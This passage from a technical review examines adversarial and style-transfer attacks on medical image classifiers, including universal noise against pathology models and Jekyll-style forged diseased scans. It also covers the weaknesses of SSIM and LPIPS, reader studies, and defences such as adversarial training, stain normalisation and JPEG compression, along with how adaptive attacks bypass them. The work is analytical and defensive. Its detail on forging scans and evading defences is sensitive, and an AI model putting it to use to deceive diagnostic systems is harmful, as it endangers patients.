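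STAR's improvement is large enough to suggest that Luo and colleagues are at least partly right. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from flat regions, because STAR also applies random resizing and other techniques that earlier researchers had introduced to improve transfer, and the ablation doesn't test them separately. When the ablation removes the classifier loss, the success rate falls from 99% to 71% according to the paper's text, but to 85% according to its table.

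Either figure is surprisingly high. In the main formula, that loss is the only term that involves the classifier, so removing it should leave only stylisation with an artwork. If Luo and colleagues removed the whole term, stylisation alone fooled the classifier at least 71% of the time. They may instead have removed only the search for disturbances, in which case the ablation doesn't measure how often stylisation alone fools the classifier.

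### Shared features in pathology models

Minagi and colleagues suggested that developers could avoid ImageNet's weaknesses by pretraining on unlabelled medical images. Pathology foundation models do roughly this, learning from huge collections of tissue slides before developers add a small classifier for each task. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, an October 2025 preprint by Wang, Yang and colleagues, suggests that shared features remain a weakness in these models.

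Wang and colleagues' attack adds one fixed noise pattern to every image instead of using style transfer. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 20 brightness levels out of 255, and they optimised it on 900 image patches in about 13 minutes. The objective was to make the model's features for the attacked image point in as different a direction as possible from its features for the original, and it didn't involve any diagnosis.

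An adversarial pattern made using one model, UNI2-h, reduced that model's accuracy in classifying nine types of colorectal tissue to 12.27%, close to guessing. The same pattern lowered Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%, although neither model was used to make it. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

The optimisation included random masking and ignored part of the model's attention mechanism, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. Without these restrictions, the pattern overfitted to UNI2-h, doing more damage to it and less to the other models. Luo and colleagues describe the same trade-off for style attacks, so it doesn't seem to be specific to style.

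Wang and colleagues infer that the models have independently arrived at similar ways of representing tissue. This is reasonable, but the seven models they tested have other similarities. Several come from the same developers, and all are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small squares before processing it. The noise pattern often shows a visible grid that lines up with those squares, so the shared weakness may lie partly in how the models divide an image rather than in what they have learned about tissue. Attacking convolutional pathology models, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work, would help distinguish these explanations.

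## Whether the altered image really looks unchanged

Researchers often call an altered medical image "imperceptible" or "realistic", which can mean that the pixels changed only a little, that a viewer notices nothing wrong, or that the correct diagnosis is still the same (label preservation). Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Brightening a whole X-ray changes every pixel, yet a radiologist may not notice or may simply adjust the display. Erasing a small nodule changes few pixels and can leave a natural-looking X-ray, but it changes the diagnosis. A pathologist who receives a kidney slide in an unexpected stain notices at once but still finds the glomeruli.

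Label preservation matters most for deciding whether the classifier made an error. If the alteration removed the signs of disease from the image, a classifier that labels it "healthy" is correct.

### Pixel norms and SSIM

Pixel norms measure how much the pixels change, regardless of what they depict. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, where a higher number means a closer match.

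SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. The constants prevent division by zero. With the default settings in *Assessing image quality in photoacoustic imaging*, they are about 6.5 and 58.5 for an image with 256 brightness levels. The score for a whole image is usually the average over its windows.

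A simplified X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels might have a brightness of 100 everywhere except in a square nodule 10 pixels wide, where it is 140. One alteration brightens every pixel by 10 levels. Another erases the nodule by lowering its pixels to 100.

| Measure | Brighten everything by 10 | Erase the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 10 | 40 |
| $L_2$ norm | 2,240 | 400 |
| PSNR | 28.1 dB | 43.1 dB |
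| Average SSIM (11 × 11 windows) | 0.995 | above 0.99 |

Brightening the image leaves every contrast unchanged, so it has little visible effect, but its $L_2$ norm is more than five times that of erasing the nodule. Erasing the nodule also gives a higher PSNR, which indicates a closer match to the original. Only the largest pixel change is smaller for brightening, which matches how a radiologist would rank the two alterations, but this would no longer hold if the brightness shift were 50 levels.

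SSIM barely distinguishes brightening the image from erasing the nodule. Brightening doesn't affect the variances or the covariance, so only the change in mean brightness lowers the score, to 22,006.5/22,106.5 = 0.995 in the background. Erasing the nodule reduces the variance of a window half covered by it from 400 to 0, and the window's SSIM falls to 0.13. But only 400 of roughly 50,000 windows touch the nodule, so the average SSIM hardly changes.

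SSIM can also penalise a harmless change. If the same 10-level shift takes a dark region from a brightness of 10 to 20, the score there drops to 0.80. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of retinal photography, says that SSIM may miss small local alterations that matter medically, yet penalise a slight displacement of the whole image that hardly affects quality. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) includes examples in which colour differences hardly affect the score, which would be a serious gap for photographs of skin.

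SSIM became popular partly because plain squared error is a worse measure of visual quality. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, cite squared error's poor performance on this task as a reason to look for alternatives. But PSNR and SSIM were both shown to work well on everyday pictures, and *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* collects cases in which they are unsuitable for MRI, CT, retinal scans, X-rays and pathology slides.

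### Good scores with missing lesions

In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration describe a real version of the vanishing nodule. They added a simulated lesion to a brain MRI scan and reconstructed the image from reduced data. At eightfold acceleration, a neural network produced a clean picture with no lesion. This picture had a lower squared error than a conventional reconstruction at fourfold acceleration, in which the lesion was still visible.

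They also cite a CT study by Jensen and colleagues, in which readers looked for liver metastases. Images from an AI reconstruction had a better signal-to-noise ratio than standard ones, and the readers rated them slightly higher for quality, at 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. But the AI images were less useful for diagnosis, since the readers found 136 of the 161 lesions in them and 159 in the standard images. The AI images also used a lower radiation dose, so it's unclear whether the reconstruction or the dose caused the drop.

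None of these examples involved an attack on a classifier. An attacker's optimisation is more concerning because it searches for an image that satisfies its objective, and that objective has no term for lesions.

### LPIPS and metric circularity

LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the feature maps. At each position in a layer, it scales the channel values to unit length, multiplies each channel by a fixed weight and takes the squared difference between the two images. It then averages these differences over positions and sums the results across layers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang and Isola, 2018) introduced LPIPS with a large set of human judgements. People saw a reference patch and chose which of two altered patches was closer to it. Deep features predicted their choices much better than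 older measures. The participants judged how alike the patches looked, which is a different task from identifying the disease an image shows.

LPIPS can miss a fading lesion because it scales the channel responses at each position to unit length. Suppose two channels respond to a nodule with values of 3 and 4, which scale to 0.6 and 0.8. If the nodule fades and both responses halve, to 1.5 and 2, the scaled values are still 0.6 and 0.8, so the LPIPS difference at that position is zero. The content loss of Gatys and colleagues would be ½ × (1.5² + 2²) = 3.125. In a real network the channels rarely shrink by exactly the same factor, so LPIPS would usually detect some of the change.

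Otherwise the two measures are very similar. According to *E-LPIPS* (2019), earlier distances between VGG features differ from LPIPS only in minor details. The VGG16 version of LPIPS compares features from the last convolutional layer before each of the five pooling layers (*AEROBLADE*, 2024). Style attacks typically measure content at conv4_2 of VGG-19, a very similar network, and the corresponding block of VGG16 contains one of the five convolutional layers that LPIPS uses.

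An attack that minimises a VGG content loss is therefore partly optimising for a low LPIPS, so a low score is weak evidence that the image looks unchanged. A high LPIPS would be more informative, because it would show that the style and classifier losses had overpowered the content loss. In the fifteen-disease attack by Pal and colleagues, which used a VGG-19 perceptual loss, the clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images despite good LPIPS scores.

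Switching the network behind LPIPS to AlexNet or SqueezeNet, for example, would reduce the circularity but not remove it. Zhang and Isola found that features from quite different networks agree with human judgements, which suggests that they also agree fairly well with one another. A measure without deep features, such as SSIM, is more independent, but SSIM has the faults described above. The best check is a clinician's judgement, because it played no part in the optimisation.

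### Measuring more than the success rate

In 2026, Curl and colleagues tested whether the success rate of a medical attack is related to how much it damages the image. They ran seven bounded-noise attacks at five pixel bounds against four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, using tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They made each attack on one network and tested it on every network of the same family, which gave 3,500 combinations. For each combination, they recorded the success rate, SSIM, PSNR and $L_2$ norm. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

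| Pair of measures | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM and PSNR | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SSIM and $L_2$ norm | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Success rate and SSIM | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Success rate and PSNR | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Success rate and $L_2$ norm | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The measures of damage correlate with one another, but the success rate is almost unrelated to any of them. Increasing the pixel bound sixteenfold raised the success rate of transferred attacks on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate alone does not adequately measure risk, and that researchers should report several measures.

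The recommendation is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The networks had no medical training, so they were probably wrong about many images before the attack, and Curl and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success. Random guessing among the seven skin, nine tissue and five retinal classes would be wrong 86%, 89% and 80% of the time. All six attacks that used a single surrogate had transfer success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, as one would expect if most of the counted successes were ordinary errors. If so, larger changes to the images could raise the success rate only a little. In Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-ray audit, where the network did have medical training, larger bounds did considerably more damage.

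Arithmetic also explains part of the close agreement among the other measures. PSNR and the $L_2$ norm are both calculated from the squared pixel changes, so when one rises the other must fall. Curl and colleagues did not use LPIPS, human viewers or style attacks, so their study does not show how visible the restyling of a scan would be. They also did not check whether the altered images still supported the same diagnosis.

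### When texture is the evidence

A style loss encourages texture changes anywhere in an image, and doctors often rely on texture to diagnose disease. Pneumonia can appear on an X-ray as a hazy opacity. In a mole, dermatologists examine the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines whose regularity helps them judge whether the mole is dangerous. Clusters of tiny calcium deposits in the breast, called microcalcifications, appear as white specks. Matching the Gram matrix of a healthy image could thin the haze, even out the mesh or remove the specks without changing the outline of any organ.

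How much a change of texture matters depends on the disease. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, removed fine detail from 720 mammography exams by blurring them at nine levels, from none to extreme. Ten radiologists and five neural networks then judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Blurring made both groups less confident and less accurate on microcalcifications. On soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it worsened the networks' performance but had no measurable effect on the radiologists.

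The soft tissue result is what an attacker wants, because the network's predictions get worse while the clinician's diagnosis stays the same. Much of the fine detail that the networks used lay outside the regions the radiologists found suspicious. With microcalcifications, however, blurring destroys the evidence of cancer, so a network that no longer detects it has not been fooled in any useful sense. A style attack adds texture as well as removing it, so the exact results may not carry over. Still, the same attack setting could plausibly leave the label valid for one kind of lesion but not for another.

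Success rates should therefore count only the images whose correct label is unchanged. If an attack changes the classifier's answer on 90 of 100 images and clinicians still see the original disease in 74% of those 90, the success rate is about 67%.

### Jekyll puts the disease into the picture

In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) describe an attack that turns a healthy person's scan into one in which a disease is visible. They treat this as style transfer, where the content is whatever identifies the patient, such as the shape of the ribs or the pattern of blood vessels in the retina, and the style is the state of health. They argue that an ordinary adversarial X-ray would fail wherever a radiologist also looks at it, because the patient still appears healthy.

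Jekyll adds two losses to CycleGAN. An identity loss compares the original and the forgery in the features of a network trained to recognise patients. A disease loss falls as a pretrained classifier becomes more confident that the forgery shows the chosen disease. Targeted style attacks use the same loss, $-\log p_t$, to cause a wrong diagnosis. It can be low whether the image really shows the disease or only deceives the classifier. But Jekyll's generator also learns from thousands of real diseased scans, and a discriminator penalises forgeries that don't resemble them, so its training encourages actual signs of disease.

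Mangaokar and colleagues tested the forgeries with separate classifiers, trained on different patients. The table also gives results for a plain CycleGAN, which is their method without the disease and identity losses.

| Disease inserted | Jekyll: disease found | Jekyll: patient recognised | CycleGAN: disease found | CycleGAN: patient recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 82.8% | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.2% |
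| Pleural effusion | 95.7% | 94.4% | 44.2% | 96.9% |
| Proliferative diabetic retinopathy | 100% | 88.4% | 96.7% | 85.0% |

In the CycleGAN columns, a plain CycleGAN trained on healthy and diseased collections produced apparent disease in 44% to 97% of cases, even though its training included no loss term for producing disease. These rates suggest how often a texture attack that uses CycleGAN, such as the one by Gu and colleagues, could accidentally change the true label.

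Three doctors experienced with chest X-rays then looked for an enlarged heart in 150 images. They did not know that 50 of the images were forgeries. A majority saw the disease in 80% of the forgeries and in 88% of the real diseased X-rays. In a second task, they knew that some images were fake and tried to pick them out. They were right 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Mangaokar and colleagues found no significant difference between the 80% and the 88%, but with 50 images in each group the true gap could be anything from about −6 to 22 points. The doctors were residents in internal and general medicine rather than radiologists, and the forgeries were only 256 by 256 pixels. Mangaokar and colleagues also chose the diseased X-rays, both real and forged, from those a classifier had rated more than 80% likely to show the disease. Even so, most of the forged X-rays evidently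 showed what looked like an enlarged heart.

A classifier that reports an enlarged heart on such an X-ray has read the image correctly, even though the patient doesn't have the condition. Jekyll is a serious form of fraud, but it gives no evidence that classifiers misread textures. It also shows why a test of realism can't establish that an altered image has kept its original label. Jekyll's forgeries would pass the survey that Duan and colleagues ran for AdvCam, and probably the physicians' evaluation of altered CT scans too, since both asked how real the images looked.

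### Radiologists and forged mammograms

Breast radiologists were somewhat better at spotting altered mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021). Two GANs altered the mammograms, one by inserting signs of cancer and the other by removing them. The alterations reversed the classifier's answer on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly. Five radiologists then judged 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure.

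| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images identified | Real images identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% |

The two columns have to be read together, because reader 2 caught more forgeries than reader 3 but also rejected about a third of the real mammograms. Reader 5 was barely better than chance. Zhou and colleagues then showed the readers 100 real images beside their altered versions and repeated the test with new images. Reader 3 improved from 35% to 51%, while reader 5 fell from 44% to 27%.

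The radiologists made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the inserted cancers looked like cancer to them. The classifier's scores are weak evidence that they did. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the real mammograms and 0.94 on the altered ones, where Zhou and colleagues scored it against the reversed labels. It therefore agreed better with the intended diagnoses than with the true ones. This could happen if the altered images clearly showed disease or health, or if the GANs had exploited features that only a network responds to. A diagnosis from each radiologist would have helped to settle the question.

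### The pathologist test

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2021), Foote, Asif and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect tumour cells in small patches of breast tissue, where it reached an AUROC of 0.96, and attacked it with PGD. They chose 20 patches with tumour that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They asked a pathologist who didn't know the labels to diagnose the original and the attacked version of each patch, in two sets.

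| | Original patches | Attacked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour found, set 1 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Tumour found, set 2 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The network was wrong on all 20 attacked patches, and the pathologist did as well on them as on the originals. This is direct evidence of label preservation, which most attack studies lack, but it is very limited. Only one pathologist took part. Every patch contained tumour, so someone who answered "tumour" each time would have scored 20 out of 20, and the test could not show whether an attack makes healthy tissue look cancerous. The totals also don't show whether the pathologist missed the same patches before and after the attack. Even if no label had changed in these 20 images, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 14%.

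Foote and colleagues describe the alterations as imperceptible to trained pathologists. Their test doesn't support that claim, because the pathologist was asked to label the tissue, not to look for alterations. The claim is still plausible, since the attack worked even when no pixel changed by more than the smallest possible step. But such faint noise was always likely to leave tumour cells recognisable, so the result is limited evidence about style attacks such as tAdv, whose largest pixel changes averaged about 50 brightness levels.

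### What an adequate reader study would need

*Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms* describes human readers performing a diagnostic task as the gold standard for assessing medical image quality, but notes that such studies are slow and expensive and that most researchers fall back on SSIM or PSNR. A reader study of a style attack would have to ask readers both to diagnose the image and to judge whether it looks real, and the two tasks need to be set up differently.

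When making a diagnosis, clinicians should see one image at a time and not know that some images are altered. A clinician who sees both versions of a scan may remember the first diagnosis and repeat it. Makino and colleagues avoided this by showing every radiologist the same exams once each, with the severity of blurring chosen at random. A style transfer study could likewise choose at random whether each clinician sees the original scan, the attacked image, or a version restyled without the classifier loss. The last version would show whether clinicians missed a diagnosis because of the restyling itself or because the image was optimized to fool the classifier. The test set should include healthy and diseased patients, and both failed and successful attacks.

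Some clinicians should also read the same unaltered images twice, weeks apart, to measure how often their answers change without an attack. The pathologist in Foote and colleagues' test found tumour in 17 of the original patches in one set and 18 in the other, so at least one answer changed for an unchanged patch. If clinicians change their answers on 10% of unaltered X-rays and 26% of attacked ones, the attack accounts for roughly 16 of those 26 percentage points.

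To test realism, a study has to ask radiologists about the image itself after they have finished their diagnoses. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* describes a workable format for unpaired viewing, in which three breast specialists saw 180 mammograms one at a time, half of them synthetic, and rated each on a six-step scale from certainly fake to certainly real. With these ratings, a study can separate a reader's ability to tell the images apart from a general tendency to call images fake. Showing the original beside the altered image is a stricter test because it can expose a faint change that no one would notice in the altered image alone. Paired viewing is less like clinical work, where the original would not be available, but it lets a radiologist point to what changed and say whether it matters.

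Radiologists should judge the images under the viewing conditions they have in the clinic. There they adjust brightness and contrast, compare earlier scans and, as Makino and colleagues note, often have to zoom in a long way to see microcalcifications. Shrinking an image to 224 by 224 pixels may erase these details before any attack begins. Reduced resolution can also change how well people spot forgeries. Zhou and colleagues lowered the resolution of all their mammograms. When they lowered it further, one reader identified 61% of the altered images instead of 29%, while another identified 31% instead of 51%.

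Because readers vary this much, three or five are too few to show what radiologists in general would see. A study also needs enough images, however many readers it has. Even if no diagnosis changed, it would need 59 independent images to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of changed diagnoses was below 5%, and 299 to show that it was below 1%.

Researchers should also report results separately for each kind of finding. In the patients Zhou and colleagues studied, 73% of the cancers were masses and 27% were calcifications. If an attack preserved every mass but erased half the calcifications in a set with that mix, the labels would still be correct for 86.5% of the cancers.

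## Defences and how far they hold

A hospital can defend a classifier by changing its training, cleaning images before classification, rejecting suspicious images, or preventing anyone from altering the files. Researchers have tested most of these defences against bounded pixel noise but rarely against style attacks.

Tests of defences also tend to be too easy. A defence may stop every existing attack and still fail against an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Their inventors had already run adaptive attacks on nearly all of them, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. They point out that someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack. Surviving a fixed list of attacks is therefore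 only a first check.

### Why bounded training need not cover style

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images with their correct labels. Dong and colleagues write the standard version as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum finds the most harmful change that moves no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network resists it. Changes larger than $\epsilon$ never enter the calculation.

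Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray as diseased when the average brightness of the lungs exceeds 120, and a healthy patient's lungs average 105. The attacks used in training, with a bound of 8 levels, can raise that average to 113 at most. The classifier labels all these images correctly, so the training does little to reduce its reliance on brightness. A style attack that brightens the lungs by 20 levels raises the average to 125 and causes a false alarm. This would help explain why Xu and colleagues' feature-statistics attack succeeded so often against a PGD-trained model.

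Raising the bound to 50 levels would not solve the problem, because changes that large can hide a lesion or draw a false one, and training on them would then teach the network a wrong label. Dong and colleagues also warn that adversarial training generally lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which is unacceptable in many medical applications. They describe a medical method that limits this loss by using a smaller training attack where necessary, but the training then covers large style changes even less well.

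### Stylized Adversarial Defense

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* puts style into the training attack itself. For each original image, the method picks a random image from another class. It then takes a single step that makes the original's Gram matrix, features and predicted class more like those of the other image:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\left(\alpha L_{style} + \gamma L_{content} + \beta L_{classifier}\right)\right).$$

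The network learns to give $\hat{x}$ the original's label. A margin loss also trains it to keep the original's features closer to those of $\hat{x}$ than to those of the other image. If these distances are 3 and 5 and the required margin is 4, the loss is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2, and it reaches zero once the gap between the distances grows to 4.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the defended network classified 78.5% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 44.8% for a network given ordinary adversarial training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the figures were 71.8% and 45.4%. The defended network was also more accurate on unaltered images (93.3% against 85.7%), and it took about half as long to train because the attack used in its training takes only one step.

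All these attacks use pixel noise. The researchers did not test a style attack or use medical images. Their training images stay within 8 brightness levels of the originals, so the style loss influences the pattern of faint noise but never produces a visibly restyled picture. In the ablation, the style loss gave the least robustness of the three losses when each was used alone, though combining all three worked best.

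Tests with ordinary image corruptions better approximate a change of style. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained network, TRADES (a form of adversarial training) and the stylized defence.

| Change to the image | Normal training | TRADES | Stylized defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 92.1% | 43.1% | 88.9% |
| Fog | 91.8% | 60.3% | 86.9% |
| Brightness | 93.7% | 80.6% | 92.1% |
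| Colour saturation | 93.3% | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| JPEG compression | 78.8% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Mean of 18 corruptions | 86.3% | 76.6% | 89.0% |

TRADES made the network far worse at handling changes of contrast, so training against bounded noise can increase sensitivity to some changes of appearance. The stylized defence avoids most of this damage, but it is still slightly worse than normal training on the image changes in the first four rows, which are the most similar to style changes. Its higher mean comes largely from its results on noise, compression and some kinds of blur.

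The defence did better against large local changes. When an attacker could cover an 11-by-11-pixel square, about 12% of the picture, accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 13.0% for normal training and 7.0% for ordinary adversarial training. This is some evidence that the defence protects against changes beyond the pixel bound, although covering part of a picture is very different from restyling it.

The researchers also checked for gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier robust. The defence passed their checks; for example, attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than attacks on the network itself. However, moving from PGD to the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. These attacks usually differ in the loss they optimise, and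 Tramèr and colleagues say that changing the loss typically changes results by a few points or less. The PGD results may therefore overstate the network's robustness.

An adaptive test would target each wrong class in turn, using many steps and several losses. To test protection against style-based attacks, it would also run AdvCam, with its combined loss, and the feature-statistics attack directly through the defended network at increasing strengths. For medical images, clinicians would have to confirm that the original labels still applied to the altered images.

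### Style augmentation

Style augmentation is a simpler defence that restyles training images at random and keeps their labels, so that the network learns to rely less on appearance. Heitzer, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this on a difficult task in *Colormap augmentation*. They trained a U-Net to outline the liver on MRI scans, then tested it on CT scans, which it had never seen.

Their style network computed a style for each scan, mixed it equally with a random style based on a collection of paintings, and applied the result to half the training images. They compared this with BigAug, a standard mixture of distortions, and with their own method, which recolours each grey image using one of 32 colour scales. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, and a perfect match scores 100%.

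| Training | CHAOS CT | BTCV | TCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 56.2% | 33.4% | 56.7% |
| BigAug | 68.2% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| Random styles | 79.5% | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| Random colour scales | 83.1% | 68.9% | 81.0% |

Random styles helped on all three CT collections, by 23 to 43 points. The 83.1% for colour scales may be too high, because Heitzer and colleagues chose which colour scale to test by comparing results, and 83.1% is also the score they quote for the scale they chose.

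These gains come from tests on a natural difference between scanners, in which nobody searched for the most harmful style. This matters because average performance can hide rare failures. Suppose one style in 1,000 makes a classifier miss a tumour. A test with 100 random styles has about a 90% chance of finding no failure, while an attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Even when Xu and colleagues trained on deliberately harmful styles, they gained only modest protection against their own attack.

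An adaptive test would use the classifier's gradients to search for the worst style for each image, and would include kinds of style not used in training.

Style augmentation can also remove diagnostic evidence from training images. A liver keeps its outline when its texture changes, so the training label stays correct. But a breast image labelled "malignant" because of microcalcifications may no longer show them after restyling. If the label stays the same, the network learns to report cancer when that evidence is missing.

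### Adapting colour and texture before transfer learning

In *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, Chen and Luo (2024) change the medical image instead of adding new styles. They argue that networks pretrained on ImageNet are vulnerable partly because medical images look so different from everyday photographs. They place two small networks in front of the pretrained one. The first extracts a texture image from the grey scan, and the second turns it into a three-channel colour image. They train all three networks together.

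Colouring a scan can distort its texture, so Chen and Luo add a loss based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs a fixed distance apart. In a row of pixels with values 2, 2, 6 and 2, the neighbouring pairs are (2,2), (2,6) and (6,2), and their average squared difference is about 10.7. If processing erased the bright pixel, all three pairs would become (2,2) and the average would fall to zero. The loss compares 40 such statistics before and after colouring, but it receives only 2% of the total weight.

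On chest CT with a ResNet18, pixel changes of 1/255 cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy to below 20% under most attacks. The adapted classifier's accuracy stayed at about 90% under BIM, 80% under PGD and FGSM, and 60% under MIFGSM, a version of BIM with momentum. At 3/255, its accuracy was about 40% under BIM and FGSM. On breast ultrasound, the adaptation gave no useful protection, and with a DenseNet121 it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 73.0% to 68.3%.

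The CT result needs a stronger test. BIM normally does more damage than FGSM, but here it did less. BIM was also the weaker attack on the undefended classifier at 1/255, so poor attack settings may explain the pattern just as well as gradient masking. An adaptive test would use random starting points and more steps, and calculate gradients through both added networks.

Chen and Luo did not test their method against style attacks. It could help if it reduced the classifier's dependence on vulnerable ImageNet features. It could also make the classifier more vulnerable, because the added networks learn to turn small differences in grey texture into colour. Running the same style attack with and without the added networks would show which effect is larger.

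### Stain normalisation and scanner harmonisation

Some processing steps that hospitals and researchers use for other reasons could weaken a style attack. One such step, stain normalisation, adjusts the colours of a tissue slide to match a reference slide. A simple version matches the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel to those of the reference, much as AdaIN does with feature maps.

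Normalising each channel of an image, by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, can remove an overall colour cast or change of contrast, but not a new local texture. Suppose an attack changes three pixels in one channel from 100, 120 and 140 to 130, 160 and 190. Both sets of values normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the attack is removed completely. If the attack instead rearranges the original values to 120, 100 and 140, the mean and standard deviation stay the same and the change survives.

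Normalising an image can also remove evidence of disease. Unusually dark cell nuclei can be a sign of cancer, and matching the slide's colours to a reference may lighten them. Fatty liver looks darker than healthy liver on CT, and standardising the liver's brightness would remove that difference.

Harmonisation methods aim to make scans from different machines comparable. Mali, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) review such methods in *Making Radiomics More Reproducible across Scanner and Imaging Protocol Variations*. One method they describe splits a CT scan into bands, from coarse structure to fine detail, and scales each band's strength towards a reference value. This could undo a style attack that made the whole scan grainier. But some lung diseases also add fine texture, and the method might weaken that too.

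Other harmonisation methods use GANs. One study in the review used a CycleGAN to match breast MRI scans from two manufacturers, with a modified discriminator to help preserve tissue shape. Another used a GAN to standardise CT scans that differed in slice thickness and radiation dose. The GAN improved the scans' appearance and made measurements more consistent, but Mali and colleagues note that nobody checked the results on a diagnostic task. That check is essential because Jekyll's comparison showed that a plain CycleGAN can insert apparent disease.

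The simplest approach is to standardise scanning. UCHealth, a US health system, reduced its MRI protocols from 168 to 66. Fewer legitimate styles would make an unusual one easier to notice, and standardisation does not alter any image after the scan.

The review assesses harmonisation as a way to make measurements reproducible, not as protection against an attacker. An adaptive test would optimise the attack with the normalisation or harmonisation step included, to find changes that survive it.

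### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If one pattern has a strength of 20 and the rounding step is 10, an attack that raises it to 23 has no effect, because 23 rounds back to 20, but an attack that raises it to 28 survives as 30. The same rounding also removes a faint calcification that contributes a strength of 4.

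Shrinking an image has a similar effect. Averaging each square of four pixels cancels changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8, but preserves a uniform change of +8. It also reduces a one-pixel speck from 40 levels brighter than its surroundings to 10. Compression and resizing therefore work best against fine noise, while a broad change of tone passes through almost unchanged.

The best direct evidence on style attacks comes from tAdv, where JPEG compression undid about two thirds of the attacks, but Bhattad and colleagues had not adapted them to compression. An attacker who expects compression has to get around JPEG's rounding step, which has no useful gradient. A standard solution, described by Tramèr and colleagues, is to apply the real processing when evaluating the image but use a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Without a test of attacks adapted in this way, the tAdv result shows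 only that compression stops many attacks that were not designed to withstand it.

Dong and colleagues warn that preprocessing is riskier for medical images than for everyday ones because the decisive region often covers only a few pixels. They describe a version of JPEG compression whose rounding steps are redesigned to remove the attack without losing too much accuracy. They also describe MedRDF, which makes several noisy copies of an image, removes the noise from each and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. MedRDF's evaluation used pixel attacks, so its effect on style-transfer attacks is unknown.

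### Detecting an attack by adding noise

A detector only has to flag an image for someone to examine, not recover the correct diagnosis. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced a simple method that compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. A large difference suggests an attack.

In an early test on handwritten digits, an attack adapted to one adversarial-example detector succeeded at most 1% of the time within the usual pixel bound. Sharma and Chen later broke that detector with a stronger attack, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten other detectors with an attack loss chosen to suit each one.

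*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical images. Its detector adds faint random noise, usually with a standard deviation of 3% of the brightness range, and measures how much the predicted probability changes. It repeats this eight times and takes the median change. It classifies an image as attacked if that median exceeds twice the standard deviation seen in unaltered images.

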